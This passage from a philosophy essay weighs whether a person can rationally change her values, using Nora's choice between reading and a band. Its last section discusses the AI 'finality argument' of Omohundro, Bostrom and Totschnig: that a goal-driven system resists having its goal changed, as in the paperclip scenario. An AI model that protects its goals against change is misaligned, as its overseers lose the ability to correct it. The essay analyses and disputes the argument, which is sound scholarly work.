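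Korsgaard answers, as she did to the paradox of self-constitution, that the process never stops, so people always have some identities to act on while they revise others. Carlsmith accepts this as a description of people from the outside, but thinks that a person trying to choose her identities freely can't take any of them for granted. This seems too strict, since Miguel judged his Catholicism as a doctor and a patriot without having to give up all three identities at once. Carlsmith's argument is stronger when none of a person's other identities favours the change, which is also when present values help least.

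He suggests that Korsgaard should soften her claim that people can stop treating any of their identities as a source of reasons. If there were some identities a person couldn't step back from, she would always have a basis for choosing. This would bring Korsgaard's view much closer to Frankfurt's. It would help Nora only if one of those identities related to books or music.

### Too many ideal selves

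The appeal to an ideal self has problems outside Korsgaard's theory too, and some philosophers who are attracted to it have argued for them most forcefully. More information rules out the petrol, but it also adds options. If Nora knew what everything was like, she might find she would love sailing, running a hospice, or many other things she has never considered. A perfectly informed Nora who discovered music first might end up with different values from one who discovered it last. There would then be many ideal Noras, all well informed and reasoning correctly, who disagreed about how she should live.

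Nora's ideal selves could vote, but even if some voting system always produced a winner, the real Nora couldn't work out the result. She might also have little reason to care about a compromise that they had backed for incompatible reasons. She could instead follow the ideal self most like her present self, but the point of imagining ideal selves was to correct it. A more promising suggestion is that she should decide which ideal self to trust, much as people choose a role model. She would still be choosing with her present values, but only among lives that make sense given all the facts.

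It is also hard to say what counts as an improvement. A year in the band might show Nora what is good about music, or it might just change her attitudes without showing her anything, as a year in a cult would. If we use her present attitudes to tell which has happened, we rely on the attitudes that were supposed to be corrected. We could use her improved attitudes instead, but then we would first have to know which changes improve them. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough, because people who have been successfully brainwashed are also grateful for it.

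Suppose both problems were solved and the ideal Nora existed. She knows all about reading and performing, and her friends are waiting for an answer. She can't decide by asking what a fully informed Nora would choose, because she is the fully informed Nora. If that is the only way she has learned to decide, she will never reach a decision. So at some point a person has to settle what she values without copying the answer from anyone, even an ideal self, and in that sense she partly creates herself.

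This resembles Sartre's view but is more modest, because Nora doesn't have to choose from nothing. She loves certain books, she has heard the band, and she may know that she has been restless since the spring. These can guide her without determining a single right answer. The ideal selves are still useful as advisers. If every well-informed version of Nora would refuse the drug that makes people love staring at walls, she has a good reason to refuse it.

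### Agents with a fixed goal

Some writers on artificial intelligence apply the rule of present values very strictly. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a goal will protect that goal from being changed. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, attributes the same reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, among others, and calls it the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every possible action by its final goal. It will never change that goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve the goal, and it has no higher goal that could justify the change. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, likewise notes that this resistance to change is attributed to agents that always seek to maximise their expected utility.

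If Nora were such an agent and reading were her final goal, she would compare 2 with 10 and turn the band down. Her loneliness and curiosity would matter only if they affected how much she read. The word "never" is slightly too strong, because changing a goal can occasionally serve it. For example, a machine that cared only about how many books people read would have reason to stop caring about books if someone offered to build a thousand libraries in return.

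In Bostrom's example, people give a machine the goal of making paper clips. It becomes vastly more intelligent than they are, keeps the goal, and turns the universe into paper clips. Supporters of the argument also find some hope in it, because a machine whose goal was to serve humanity would keep that goal too.

One objection is that people do change their final goals. Totschnig reports the usual reply, that evolution has left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences, so they never had a truly final goal to change. He grants that this is probably right in some cases but has two further arguments.

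The first is about what a goal means. Totschnig borrows a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen: if the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it, are the things it makes still paper clips? The answer depends on how the machine understands the world, which will change as it learns. More precise instructions wouldn't completely solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. An instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would be very puzzling today. Totschnig concludes that a machine that keeps reinterpreting its goal is, for all practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal is.

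This is a good reason to doubt that people could predict what such a machine would do, but a weaker reason to think that the machine would adopt a new goal. When Samantha heard her niece apologise and wondered what kindness really was, she was still trying to be kind. A machine that worked out what its makers meant by "paper clip" could likewise still be trying to do what they had asked.

Totschnig's second argument is about whether the goal is valid. He thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has no force unless some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it could justify by values it recognised. He concludes that people need not fear the paper clip machine, but can't expect an obedient superhuman servant either.

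But understanding a standard doesn't always lead someone to act on it. An atheist can know what would make an action sinful and not care. A machine might understand how people justify their goals, and even be able to show that making endless paper clips is unjustified by their standards, without being any less disposed to make them. Similarly, Carlsmith's businessman knew all about poverty and could still ask how much it should matter to him. Totschnig's argument requires the machine to care whether its goal is justified, and its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will.

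The idea of a fixed goal also suggests that an agent's goal makes it the agent it is. On this view, a machine that pursues paper clips would become a different agent if its goal changed, so it would have no more reason to change its goal than to build a rival. The argument from stable contents relied on a similar premise about people. Totschnig denies that an agent has a well-defined final goal that is separate from its understanding of the world. He doesn't put this objection in terms of identity, but if he is right, a fixed goal can't be what makes a machine the same agent over the years, because what the goal means to it will change as it learns.

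Rejecting that premise doesn't refute the finality argument. Nora will be the same woman whether she reads or performs, but she still has to decide tonight by something she cares about tonight. Similarly, a machine could remain the same machine after a change of goal, yet have no reason to make the change unless it had some further concern, such as whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Most people do have that concern. Nora can look at the 10 she gives to reading and wonder whether books deserve it. A defender of the finality argument could say that her real final goal is therefore to live in a worthwhile way, and that she will never change that. Perhaps she won't, but this goal differs from making paper clips because she doesn't know exactly what it requires. She can't protect it by refusing to change, and joining the band may be one way to find out what it requires.
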